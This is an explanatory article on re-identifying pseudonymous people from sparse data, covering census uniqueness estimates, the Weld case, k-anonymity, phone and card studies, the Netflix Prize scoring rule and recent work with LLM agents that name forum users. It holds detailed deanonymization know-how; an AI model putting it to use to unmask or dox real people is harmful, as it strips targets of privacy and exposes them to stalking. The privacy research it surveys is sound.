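# Re-identifying pseudonymous people from sparse data: from the Netflix Prize attack to language models

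## What re-identification is and how its success is measured

Re-identification means linking a record or an account that carries no name to the person behind it. Many papers call it deanonymization. It works because a combination of facts can fit only one person, even when thousands of people share each fact. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used census data to estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth single out 87 percent of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a combination of film ratings can also single out a person, using data that Netflix had released. Both attacks needed data that was already in tables. Since 2023 researchers have shown that language models can extract comparable facts from ordinary posts, and in 2026 several groups used AI agents to get from such facts to a name. These agents are language models that work through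 a task in many steps with tools such as web search.

An invented forum user, "copperfinch", never gives a name but mentions living in a particular town of 30,000 people, complains about work as an electrician, and writes several posts about restoring old valve radios. The town cuts the number of candidates from about eight billion to 30,000. If one resident in 500 is an electrician, 60 remain. If one person in 100 restores radios, the expected number of restorers among the other 59 electricians is about 0.6, and there is a 55 percent chance that there are none. One more detail, such as the age of a child, would probably be enough to identify the user.

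Copperfinch is a pseudonymous account, meaning that its posts share one stable invented name with no public tie to a real one. Because the name is stable, a reader can combine details from posts written years apart. A direct identifier, such as a full name or an email address, identifies a person by itself. The town, the trade and the hobby are quasi-identifiers, details that many people share but that together can single someone out. To link them to a name, the attacker needs auxiliary information, which is anything already known about the target or available from another source, such as a trade register or a radio club's newsletter. A linkage attack matches records in one source to records in another through the details they share.

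The line between direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers is less clear than their definitions imply. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, prepared interview transcripts for a re-identification test and removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed personal web addresses and social media handles from forum profiles but kept institutions and the names of people connected to the profile's owner. Such choices partly determine how hard a test is. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, used no fixed list and treated whatever the attacker knows about a target as an identifier for that target. This approach suits free text because nobody can list in advance what a post will reveal.

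### Bits of identifying information

One bit of information halves the number of candidates. Thirty-three halvings are enough to get from everyone alive to one person, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, an American digital-rights group, gives the general formula in a primer:

$$\Delta S = -\log_2 \Pr(X = x)$$

Here Pr(X = x) is the probability that the fact holds for a random person, and ΔS is the number of bits the fact contributes. A star sign gives 3.58 bits, and a birthday without the year gives 8.51. Rare values give more bits than common ones. Based on 2007 population figures, living in ZIP code 90210 (Beverly Hills, 21,733 residents) gave 18.21 bits, while living in 40203 (Louisville, 452 residents) gave 23.81. Copperfinch's town gives about 18.1 bits, the trade 9.0 and the hobby 6.6, for a total of 33.7.

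That sum assumes that the three facts are independent. A fact that overlaps with what is already known adds fewer bits than it would alone, and sometimes none. As EFF points out, a star sign adds zero bits once the birthday is known, and "Capricorn" adds 1.63 bits instead of 3.58 for someone already known to have a December birthday. The probability of each new fact should therefore be calculated given everything already learned. Electricians are presumably more likely than other people to restore radios. If one in ten of them does, the hobby adds 3.3 bits and about six other candidates remain. Ordinary posts contain many such overlaps, such as between job and income or income and neighbourhood, so adding up separately calculated bits will usually overstate how much the attacker has learned.

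Having enough bits in total also doesn't guarantee that a given person is unique. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook puts ZIP code, sex and birth date together at 29.7 bits, which is more than enough on average for a US population between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹. But people are not spread evenly over the possible combinations, and two of Louisville's 452 can easily share a birthday. Sweeney estimated that the combination is unique for 87 percent of the US population.

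### From record linkage to privacy attacks

Statisticians had worked out most of this arithmetic before anyone used it to breach privacy. They called the task record linkage, a term the American statistician H. L. Dunn introduced in 1946. According to the encyclopedia entry *Record Linkage*, Dunn compared each person's life to a book and linkage to assembling its pages.

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues used a computer to link records. To study hereditary disease and fertility, they wanted to connect 34,138 births from one year in British Columbia with the parents' marriages, which they sought among 114,471 marriages from a ten-year period. Both files contained names, and the matching relied heavily on their combination. Most brides' surnames recurred often, but nearly 80 percent of the pairs of husband's and wife's surnames occurred only once.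 About one true link in ten had a discrepancy, such as a misspelt surname or a wrong birthplace, so requiring perfect agreement would have missed many families.

Newcombe and colleagues therefore let each item add to or subtract from a running score. The weight of an agreement or disagreement was

$$\log_2 p_L - \log_2 p_F$$

where *p*<sub>L</sub> is how often it occurs in pairs that truly belong together and *p*<sub>F</sub> how often it occurs in pairs that chance has thrown together. A score of 4 means odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a link, and 10 means roughly 1,000 to 1. If both spouses came from British Columbia on both records, that counted for little; if one came from Switzerland and the other from New Zealand, it counted for a great deal. For items with few errors the weight of an agreement reduces to minus the logarithm of the item's frequency, which is the EFF formula again. The method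 found about 98.3 percent of the potential links, and 0.7 percent of its links were spurious. Newcombe and colleagues warned that this contamination would grow in proportion to the size of the marriage file.

Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, supplied the theory in *Theory for Record Linkage*. Their rule classifies a pair of records as a link if its score is above an upper threshold, a non-link if it is below a lower one, and otherwise a "possible link" that somebody has to check by hand. They proved that, for any two tolerated error rates, a rule of this form leaves the fewest pairs undecided. To add up the weights they had to assume that errors in different fields, such as name and address, are independent, and that chance agreements are too. The "possible link" is an early form of the attacker's freedom not to guess, which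 matters a good deal in the recent studies.

In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective on their Netflix paper, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) credit these early linkage papers with the core insight. The data had since changed. Work up to and including Sweeney's relied on demographic fields because databases held little else, and a publisher could weaken such an attack by making a few fields coarser. Records of films watched or places visited contain hundreds or thousands of observations per person, so coarsening a few of them no longer helps.

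### Unique, matched or named

Claims about re-identification often mix up three outcomes that need different evidence. A person is unique if no one else in a dataset, or in a population, shares the known combination of details. The science writer Brian Hayes (2014) found that he was probably the only man in his ZIP code with his birth date. He calls such a combination a "data identity", separate from his legal one. Someone who is unique in a dataset may not be unique in the population. The Netflix release covered about an eighth of the company's subscribers, so a record that was unique in the file might have matched one outside it.

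A match is a claim that two records belong to the same person. The claim can be false, and even a true match may not reveal a name. For example, someone who correctly links copperfinch to a second pseudonymous account, perhaps on a gardening forum, learns more about the person but still doesn't know their name.

Naming someone correctly requires a true match to a source that contains names. ITIF, a Washington think tank that was arguing against treating all data as personally identifiable, bases its objection in *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011) on this step. It accepts the arithmetic of bits but distinguishes recognising someone seen before from knowing who that person is. A favourite colour, for example, identifies nobody unless another database links colours to names and nobody else likes the same colour. The objection is sound, since a uniqueness figure alone doesn't show how many people an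 attacker could name. But how reassuring it is depends on how hard the second source is to find, and an agent with web search makes finding it much easier than it was in 2011.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its glossary. It uses "correct re-identifications" only for putative ones that turn out to be right, and separately lists "attribute disclosure", in which someone learns a confidential fact about a person without necessarily identifying that person. Under the formal definitions in the 2008 Netflix paper, an attack can likewise succeed without finding the target's own record, if it returns somebody else's that is similar enough to reveal what the target's record contains.

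### A fixed pool or the whole web

The candidate pool is the set of people or accounts among which the attacker looks for the match. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated two famous attacks with AI agents and had to score them differently because only one had such a pool. In the Netflix case, the agent received a noisy fragment of one person's ratings and 1,000 rating histories, exactly one of which belonged to that person, so the result is a success rate. In the other case, which used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, the agent had no list to choose from. It had to infer a rough profile from the searches, look for people on the web who fitted it, and corroborate one of them. Nobody knows how many of the AOL histories could lead to a name, so Ko and colleagues report only the number of identities they could confirm.

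Even with a fixed pool, a success rate means little without the pool's size. A random guess between two candidates is right half the time, but picking the right person from 10,000 takes far better evidence. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), chance matches become a danger as the population size times the probability that a random person fits approaches one. If a set of details fits one stranger in a million, a pool of 10,000 strangers has about a 1 percent chance of containing a false match, and a pool of a million has about a 63 percent chance.

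Measured success also depends on the match prior, the share of targets who have any true match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues set it at 100 percent in most of their experiments, which they describe as the best case for the attacker. When few targets have a match, an attacker who names a match for every target will mostly be wrong, however good the matching.

On the open web neither quantity is known, and there is usually no list of correct identities to check matches against. Wen and Li looked for the people behind 1,250 anonymized interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The other 1,207 may include both people the search missed and people no search could find, and there is no way to tell how many of each. Wen and Li therefore built 822 synthetic interviews around real people whose identities they knew.

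### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure the success of an attacker who may decline to guess. Precision is the share of guesses that are right. Recall is the share of targets with a match in the pool whom the attacker identifies correctly. If 80 of 100 targets have a match, for example, recall is calculated out of those 80. The attacker ranks possible answers by confidence and then decides how many to give.

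| Targets answered | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52 | 48 | 52% | 65% |
| The 50 surest | 40 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| The 20 surest | 19 | 1 | 95% | 24% |

The attacker is equally skilled in every row, and only the willingness to guess changes. Recall is out of 80 because the other 20 targets cannot be found in this pool, so the correct response for them is to make no guess. A stalker with one target may accept low precision and check each lead by hand. Someone who processes thousands of accounts automatically needs higher precision, because they cannot check every match by hand and each wrong one attributes posts to the wrong person.

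Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities the researchers knew. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and abstained on 86 (the published counts fall one short of the total). Its precision was 226 out of 251, or 90 percent, and its recall was 226 out of 338, or 67 percent.

Language models can also supply the ranking themselves. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high-confidence, precision in the six strongest setups with web search rose from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. The filter also removed correct identifications, keeping between 17 and 92 percent of each model's. Their recall measure is more lenient than the one in the table, because an agent could offer several names for one interview, and the interview counted as found if one of them was right. Lermen and colleagues allow one guess per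 target, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Both measures count a shortlist as a failure, which can understate what an attacker has learned. For such cases, Narayanan and Shmatikov proposed counting the bits of information the attacker still needs to identify the person. An attacker who has narrowed copperfinch down to 60 electricians needs only 5.9 more bits if all 60 are equally likely, and fewer if some are likelier than others.

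## How many people are unique: studies of census, location and purchase records

Postcode, sex and date of birth identify people well because together they have far more possible values than a postcode has residents. With 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two sexes, there are 58,400 combinations. If *N* residents fall into these at random and every combination is equally likely, the expected share who have theirs to themselves is

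$$\left(1-\frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{N-1}$$

The formula gives about 88 percent in a postcode of 7,500 people and about 60 percent in one of 30,000. Real populations are less evenly spread by age, since few people are very old and students near a university are concentrated in a few birth years. This unevenness usually lowers the share, so the formula works better as a rough upper limit than as an estimate.

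### Sweeney's 87 percent and Golle's 63 percent

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 216 million of 248 million people in the US, or 87.1 percent, were probably unique by ZIP code, sex and birth date. The census tables gave only the number of people in each age band, so for each of 29,343 ZIP codes she compared the 1990 head count in eight bands with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The band from 19 to 24, for example, has 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. She counted everyone in that band as probably unique if the ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, and no one if it had more.

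Under this rule, the mix of ages can matter more than the number of residents. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had only 5,418 residents, but because 4,666 of them were between 19 and 24, just 13 percent of residents counted as unique. Another New York ZIP code had 37,077 residents of all ages, and all of them counted as unique.

That second result shows that the rule overestimates how many people are unique. Two people can share a combination even when there are more combinations than people. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent will be unique. For the ZIP code with 37,077 residents, the formula above gives about 53 percent.

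Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census, which lists how many males and females of each single year of age live in each ZIP code area. Only the day of birth was missing, and Golle assumed that births fall evenly over the year. Among *n* people of the same sex, birth year and ZIP code, the expected number of birthdays that exactly *k* of them share is then

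$$f_k(n)=\binom{n}{k}\,365^{\,1-n}\,364^{\,n-k}$$

Setting *k* = 1 and dividing by *n* gives the share of people who are unique, (364/365)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Golle found 63.3 percent for 2000 and 61 percent for 1990, so the ten years between the censuses do not explain the gap.

| Known besides sex | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code and full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
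| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code and year of birth | – | 0.2% |
| County and full birth date | 18% | 14.8% |

Golle lacked details of Sweeney's procedure and could not explain the discrepancy, but he suspected the coarser age data of 1990. Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule probably explains much of it. The rule overcounts unique people in every band below the threshold, and about 95 percent of ZIP codes had no band above it. In big counties it also undercounts, because it treats nobody in a crowded band as unique even though some people are. The two errors may partly cancel, which would fit the closer agreement at county level. Golle's 63 percent is the better estimate, but researchers still often cite 87 percent, as Lermen and colleagues do in the opening of their paper.

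People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. By county, sex and full birth date, 14.8 percent of Americans are unique, but 43.6 percent are in a group of five or fewer. The risk of re-identification is fairly constant up to the age of 50 and then rises. At the other extreme, Golle calculated that a 21-year-old man in the Camp Pendleton ZIP code in California shared his ZIP code, sex and age with 4,099 others.

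### The Weld case

The best-known use of these three details predates both estimates. In the mid-1990s, the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees after removing the names. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. One hospital record matched these details, and she sent it to his office.

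Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that the voter list could not prove this match. It held 54,805 voters, while Cambridge had about 99,000 residents. The hospital record could have belonged to an unregistered man with the same date of birth and ZIP code. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that no such person exists "the myth of the perfect population register". He estimates that between 150 and 175 men of Weld's age lived in the ZIP code. The chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday was 62 percent if there were 174 such men and 66 percent if there were 150.

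The objection is correct in principle, but its figures overstate the doubt because they include registered men, whom the voter list had already ruled out as possible matches. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35 percent of Cambridge adults were missing from the list. If that held for men of Weld's age, about 61 of the 174 were unregistered, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday was about 85 percent.

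Barth-Jones's stronger point is that anyone with the hospital data could have confirmed Weld's record from newspaper reports, without the voter list. Weld's illness got the kind of coverage few patients get. He had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital had admitted him, the tests he had there, the diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day.

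Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, answered two policy writers, Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, who had repeated the objection about the voter register. They point out that Sweeney needed only Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, which she could have found elsewhere if he had not been registered. She also checked the record against public facts about him. People missing from the register were still at risk, they argue, because a neighbour or colleague may know the same three details. If two people fit a record, its medical contents can show which of them it belongs to.

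The two sides are mostly talking about different attacks. Sweeney began with a named man who was almost certainly in the data and searched for his record. If the attacker knows the target is in the dataset, the details are accurate and only one record fits, that record is the target's, however many similar people live in the city. The completeness of the register matters when the attacker begins with a nameless record and has to work out whose it is. Someone trying to name the forum user copperfinch has to do this, so Barth-Jones's objection applies more to pseudonymous accounts than it did to Weld.

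### k-anonymity

One way to block such attacks is to publish no record that is unique. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others in the table. An attacker who knows all of a person's quasi-identifiers then faces at least *k* candidates and, without further knowledge, picks the right one with a probability of at most 1/*k*. In this invented example, the publisher has made four records 2-anonymous by coarsening age and ZIP code:

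| Original age | Original ZIP code | Released age | Released ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 02138 | 40–49 | 0213* | Asthma |
| 47 | 02139 | 40–49 | 0213* | Influenza |
| 61 | 02141 | 60–69 | 0214* | Cancer |
| 68 | 02142 | 60–69 | 0214* | Cancer |

Someone looking for a 47-year-old neighbour in 02139 finds two records and cannot tell which is right. But both people in the second pair have cancer, so an attacker who knows that a 61-year-old from 02141 is in the table learns the diagnosis without choosing between the records. *l*-diversity addresses this by requiring at least *l* clearly different confidential values in each group, and *t*-closeness by requiring the values in each group to be distributed much as they are in the whole table.

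All three methods need groups of people who are already fairly alike, and such groups disappear as columns are added. Twenty yes-or-no columns have over a million possible combinations. Narayanan and Felten note that the average customer in the Netflix data had 213 ratings with dates, or 426 values. To make two such customers match on every value, the publisher would have to delete or blur nearly everything that made the data useful. The publisher also has to decide which columns an attacker might know, which is feasible with age and ZIP code, but somebody may have witnessed any one of a person's purchases.

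### Phone and card records

Location data have this many-column form. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Each point in a person's record gave the hour of a connection and the antenna that carried it, so the place and time were only approximate. Four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95 percent of people in the dataset, and two were enough for more than half, as Narayanan and Felten emphasise.

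The percentage of people who are unique depends on how much each record contains. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* applied a similar test to phone users in Shenzhen, China, where four points singled out nearly 75 percent. More points raised the share only to about 80 percent. Just 37 percent of Shenzhen's users were frequent callers, compared with 80 percent in US data, and people who rarely call leave few points to match.

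De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, applied the method to card payments. Their data covered three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one unnamed industrialised country, with the date of each payment but not the time of day. In their example, an attacker knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data did both, the attacker can find all of Scott's other purchases. Knowing the shop and date of four purchases was enough to single out 90 percent of customers, and adding a rough price for each raised the share singled out by 22 percent on average. Women were somewhat easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low ones. The way customers divided their time among shops best distinguished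 these groups.

The researchers then blurred the data by merging neighbouring shops into clusters of 350, widening each date to a 15-day window and keeping only a broad price range. Four points now singled out less than 15 percent of customers, but ten singled out more than 80 percent. Coarsening therefore raises the number of facts an attacker has to collect, which is a real obstacle for a stranger but a small one for a retailer with its own purchase records.

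### Objections to the card study

In *Assessing data intrusion threats* (2015), a letter to *Science* criticizing the study, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues pointed out that it had not linked any card record to a name or shown that an attacker could reliably obtain the necessary facts about any given consumer. The data also covered only part of the country's population and left out cash purchases and other banks' cards. A customer who was unique among the 1.1 million might therefore have matched someone outside the data.

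De Montjoye and Pentland replied on the same pages with a more specific attack, in which a bank shares its customers' nameless records with a retailer and the retailer matches them to its loyalty-card data. If the attacker knows that the target uses this bank, then, as with Weld, it makes no difference whether someone outside the data matches the same data points. To the objection about cash, they answered that the attacker would need a few more data points.

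When the attacker does not know whether the target is a customer, the missing population matters, but a little more data can make up for it. If the country had 50 million people, the attacker would need about 5.5 more bits of information than for 1.1 million. Suppose everyone made one card payment a day and chose evenly among 10,000 shops. A stranger would then match a given point with a probability of one in 10,000, so each point would provide 13.3 bits. Real points provide less because people use popular shops near home, but one or two more would often be enough. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* similarly concluded that a larger dataset does not prevent re-identification when locations are recorded to about a square kilometre and an hour.

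Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, criticised how the card researchers had blurred their data. The researchers had fixed the price ranges and time windows in advance and applied them to each column separately. A range fixed in advance may contain only one actual price, and a combination of values from separately blurred columns can still be unique. Sánchez and colleagues argue that a publisher should instead group similar records and coarsen each group just enough to make its members identical.

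Sánchez and colleagues could not obtain the card data, so they tested this on 3,985,166 hospital discharges from California in 2009. Officials had already masked some values, which the researchers filled in with plausible ones. Nine quasi-identifiers, including age, ZIP code, hospital and length of stay, made almost 75 percent of the records unique. After *k*-anonymization none were unique, as the definition guarantees. With *k* = 2, the data lost less information than under the strongest column-by-column blurring they tested.

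De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, called the hospital data a textbook example that "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets". They are right on this point, because each hospital record described one admission in nine columns, and nothing connected several admissions of the same patient. In the card data, a code number linked all of a customer's purchases, as a pseudonym links a person's posts, and this allowed someone who knew four purchases to find the rest. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that such a code would have increased the risk in the hospital data.

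However, Sánchez and colleagues are right that the card study should not have called customers "reidentified", because it showed only that they were unique. Many news reports repeated the word.

### Home and work

Four random points may be hard to collect, but a person's home and workplace are much easier to learn. Philippe Golle and Kurt Partridge used US census data in 2009 to count how many workers share the same home and workplace locations. If both are known to the census block, often just a few streets, the median group is one person. At the level of the census tract, which usually has a few thousand residents, the median is 21, and at county level it is 34,980. A later survey, *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, reports that the pair singles out 5 percent of people and that a typical group is about 20, which suggests that it is quoting the tract-level result.

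Phone records can contain this pair of locations without labelling them. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* reports a study by Zang and colleagues in which an attacker who had users' addresses could identify up to 35 percent of a network's users from the two towers each person used most, probably those near home and work. Narayanan and Felten note that acquaintances usually know where someone lives and works, and that strangers can buy this information from a data broker. A forum user may also mention both places in passing.

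### How likely a match is to be right

Barth-Jones's question about doubles has a general answer. In a 2019 paper, *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye showed how to estimate the chance that a match is right when the attacker has data on only part of the population. They fit a statistical model to the available records. The model captures how common each value is and how the columns depend on each other, for example that older people are more often widowed. From this it estimates *p*, the probability that a random person has the target's combination of details. In a population of *n* people, a match on that combination is right with probability

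$$\kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}$$

The formula averages over the possible number of doubles. With no double, the match is certainly right; with one, it is right half the time; and with two, a third of the time. For Weld and the 61 unregistered men, *p* is 1/365 and *n* is 62, which gives 92 percent. Even counting all 174 men as candidates gives 80 percent. That is higher than the 62 percent chance that Weld was unique, because a match can be right by luck even when there is a double.

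In tests on 210 populations, Rocher and colleagues' model distinguished unique people from others with scores between 0.84 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. Leaving people out of a dataset therefore gives real protection against an attacker who has two or three coarse details, but almost none against one who has fifteen.

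In 2025 the same three researchers turned to how fast success falls as the pool grows, which has to be known before a result from a small laboratory pool can be applied to a larger one. The 58,400 equally likely combinations from the start of this section give a simple illustration. An attacker who knows birth date and sex and picks at random among the people who fit would be right this often:

| People in the pool | Correct identifications |
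|---|---|
| 7,500 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 78% |
| 300,000 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% |

When some combinations are common and others rare, the share of correct identifications starts to fall earlier as the population grows, but it falls more gradually because people with rare details remain identifiable. Rocher and colleagues describe this curve with a two-parameter scaling law. They estimate the parameters from small experiments, then predict the share of correct identifications in a larger population. The law closely fitted 476 such curves, for methods ranging from exact matching of records to machine learning such as face recognition, and predicted better than rules of thumb that only count bits. However, the small experiment must resemble the real task. If the people in it revealed more about themselves than most people do, the prediction for a large population will be too high.

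### From unique to named

These percentages measure how many people are unique, not how many an attacker could name, which also depends on having a second source with names in it. Narayanan and Felten make this distinction in defending the phone study. They describe uniqueness as a fact about human behaviour, while the share of people who can be re-identified depends on which datasets a particular attacker has at the time. That share can rise with every new public register or data leak, even while uniqueness stays constant for years.

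Sweeney and her team later tried to identify volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without their names, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). Of the 1,130 volunteers they examined, about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of these, or 42 percent, and the project confirmed that 97 percent of the names were correct, allowing for nicknames. On Golle's estimate, about 63 percent of the 579 would have been unique. The volunteers were not a random sample, but the difference between 63 and 42 percent gives some idea of how many people are unique but missing from the records an attacker can search.

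There is no public equivalent of a voter roll for purchases and movements. An attacker has to gather facts about a named person from receipts, restaurant check-ins, a shop's customer database or personal acquaintance. Such facts contain errors, but the uniqueness counts assume every detail is correct. If a friend dates a restaurant visit one day too late, an exact search will miss the right customer and may return someone else.

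## The Netflix Prize attack: matching sparse and noisy records

Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their attack for someone who knows only a few facts about the target and has some of them wrong. They tested it on a file that Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail service, had published on 2 October 2006 for a contest. The company was offering a million dollars to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by at least 10 percent. The file held 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given between December 1999 and December 2005. Netflix had about four million subscribers at the end of 2005, so the file covered about one in eight. Each record had a number in place of the subscriber's name and listed the films the person had rated, the stars they gave each one, from one to five, and the dates of the ratings.

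Netflix assured the public that it had removed all information identifying customers. It added that even people who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because the file was only a small sample and the company had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the second reason by asking acquaintances for their rating histories as the Netflix website displayed them. They found two of these people in the file. One person's records differed in 1 of 306 ratings, and the other's in 5 of 229. The subscribers may have caused some of these differences by changing their ratings after Netflix copied the data. This is too little noise to hide anyone, and much more would have undermined the contest, because recommendation methods depend on correlations between ratings of different films.

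### No fixed list of identifying columns

If the Netflix data were laid out as a table with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film, nearly every cell would be empty. Such data are called sparse, and hardly any two records in them are alike. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the similarity of two records by dividing the number of matching entries by the number of films that at least one of the two people had rated. If two people have each rated 200 films and have 100 of them in common, their similarity is at most 100/300, or 0.33. To reach 0.5, they would need at least 134 films in common. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the file had a similarity to theirs above 0.5, even when the researchers ignored star ratings and dates and compared only which films people had rated.

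Hundreds of people have rated every film except the rarest, so a rating of one such film does not identify anyone. *k*-anonymity requires a list of the columns an attacker might know, but each column in the Netflix data is a film, and an attacker might know someone's rating of any of them. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore asked how many of a person's ratings, of any films, an attacker must know to find that person's other ratings.

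In 2006, before the Netflix Prize attack, Dan Frankowski and colleagues matched films that users mentioned in the forum of MovieLens, a recommendation site, with those users' private ratings. Their method used every film a user had mentioned in public, 29 on average, and it had trouble with users who mentioned films they had not rated. Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted a method that worked with two to eight ratings, some of them wrong.

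They also treated errors in the attacker's knowledge and noise added by the publisher as the same problem. If the attacker believes that someone rated a film on 3 May and the file says 10 May, the mismatch is the same whether the attacker misremembered or Netflix moved the date. A method that tolerates the attacker's mistakes therefore also tolerates moderate noise in the data.

### The scoring rule

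The attacker compares the known facts with every record in the file and gives each record a score. In the simplest version, which the paper calls Scoreboard, a record scores only as well as its worst-matching fact. One completely wrong fact is then enough to rule out the right person. The version for the Netflix data, Scoreboard-RH, adds up partial scores instead:

$$\text{Score}=\sum_i \frac{1}{\ln n_i}\left(e^{-|r_i-r_i'|/1.5}+e^{-|d_i-d_i'|/30}\right)$$

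The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For each film *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of subscribers who rated it, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and *d*<sub>*i*</sub> are the stars and the date (in days) that the attacker believes to be right, and the values with a prime are those in the candidate's record. A film that the candidate has not rated adds nothing. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus signs and absolute values, but without them a closer match would not always score higher.)

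The factor in front gives rare films more weight:

| Film | Weight | Exact match adds | Match one star and 14 days off adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raters | 0.217 | 0.434 | 0.248 |
| 100,000 raters | 0.087 | 0.174 | 0.099 |

A vaguely remembered obscure film thus counts for more than a perfectly remembered blockbuster. The weights that Newcombe and colleagues used in 1959 would favour the obscure film even more. They would assign 12.2 bits to having rated the obscure film and 2.3 bits to having rated the blockbuster. That ratio is more than five to one, compared with two and a half to one under Narayanan and Shmatikov's weights, which they describe as a heuristic that worked well in practice. One likely advantage of the smaller ratio is that a single mistake about an obscure film does less damage.

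The attacker then decides whether to accept the best-scoring record as a match. Narayanan and Shmatikov divide the difference between the highest and second-highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how widely they are spread. They call the result the eccentricity. If it is 1.5 or less, the attacker makes no guess. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 and the best record scores 1.5. A runner-up score of 1.3 gives an eccentricity of 1, so the attacker makes no guess, while a runner-up score of 0.9 gives an eccentricity of 3, so the attacker accepts the match.

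Fellegi and Sunter judged each pair of records by its score alone. The gap rule also compares that score with the other candidates' scores. This helps when few facts are known, because a modest score can be convincing if everyone else scores much lower, and a high score proves little if two people share it. Requiring a larger gap raises precision and lowers recall.

Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 in the formula because they worked best on this dataset. They acknowledge that this may look like an unfair advantage, but argue that a real attacker would do the same tuning. Their argument is convincing because tuning requires no names. An attacker can take a few ratings from a released record, add errors, and check whether the method finds the original record. However, each new dataset needs its own constants, and the method works only if both sources list the same kind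 of item, such as film titles. Ordinary forum posts mostly lack such lists. When Lermen and colleagues used an adaptation of the method as a baseline on accounts with such posts, it identified almost nobody.

### How many facts are enough in theory

The paper's first theorem gives a sufficient number of facts for an attack on any dataset, however its records are distributed. It applies to the simple Scoreboard rule and assumes that the attacker's facts are approximately correct and randomly selected from the target's record. The number depends on *N*, *ε* and *δ*. *N* is the number of records. *ε* is the probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate, and it also sets how far off a fact may be and still count as correct. *δ* sets how different from the target a record must be to count as a false match. With *δ* = 0.5, a false match agrees with the target on fewer than half of the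 target's entries.

The proof is short. A false match agrees with one randomly chosen fact with a probability below 1 − *δ*, and with all *m* facts with a probability of at most (1 − *δ*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Since there are at most *N* such records, the chance that any of them survives is no more than *N*(1 − *δ*)<sup>*m*</sup>. This is at most *ε* if

$$m \ge \frac{\log N-\log\varepsilon}{-\log(1-\delta)}$$

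For the Netflix file, with *N* = 480,189, *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.5, natural logarithms give

$$m \ge \frac{13.08+3.00}{0.693}\approx 23.2$$

so 24 known attributes are enough. The calculation is easy to follow in bits. Each fact eliminates at least half of the false matches on average. It takes 18.9 halvings to get from 480,189 records to one, and another 4.3 to reduce the chance of a leftover false match to 5 percent. Because *N* enters through its logarithm, a bigger file helps the people in it very little. For all four million subscribers the bound would be 27.

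The theorem guarantees a record similar to the target's, with a similarity above 0.45 in this example. That record could belong to someone else with much the same viewing history, which the paper still counts as a breach. A second theorem covers sparse data. If hardly anyone has such a close neighbour, the record that remains must be the target's own.

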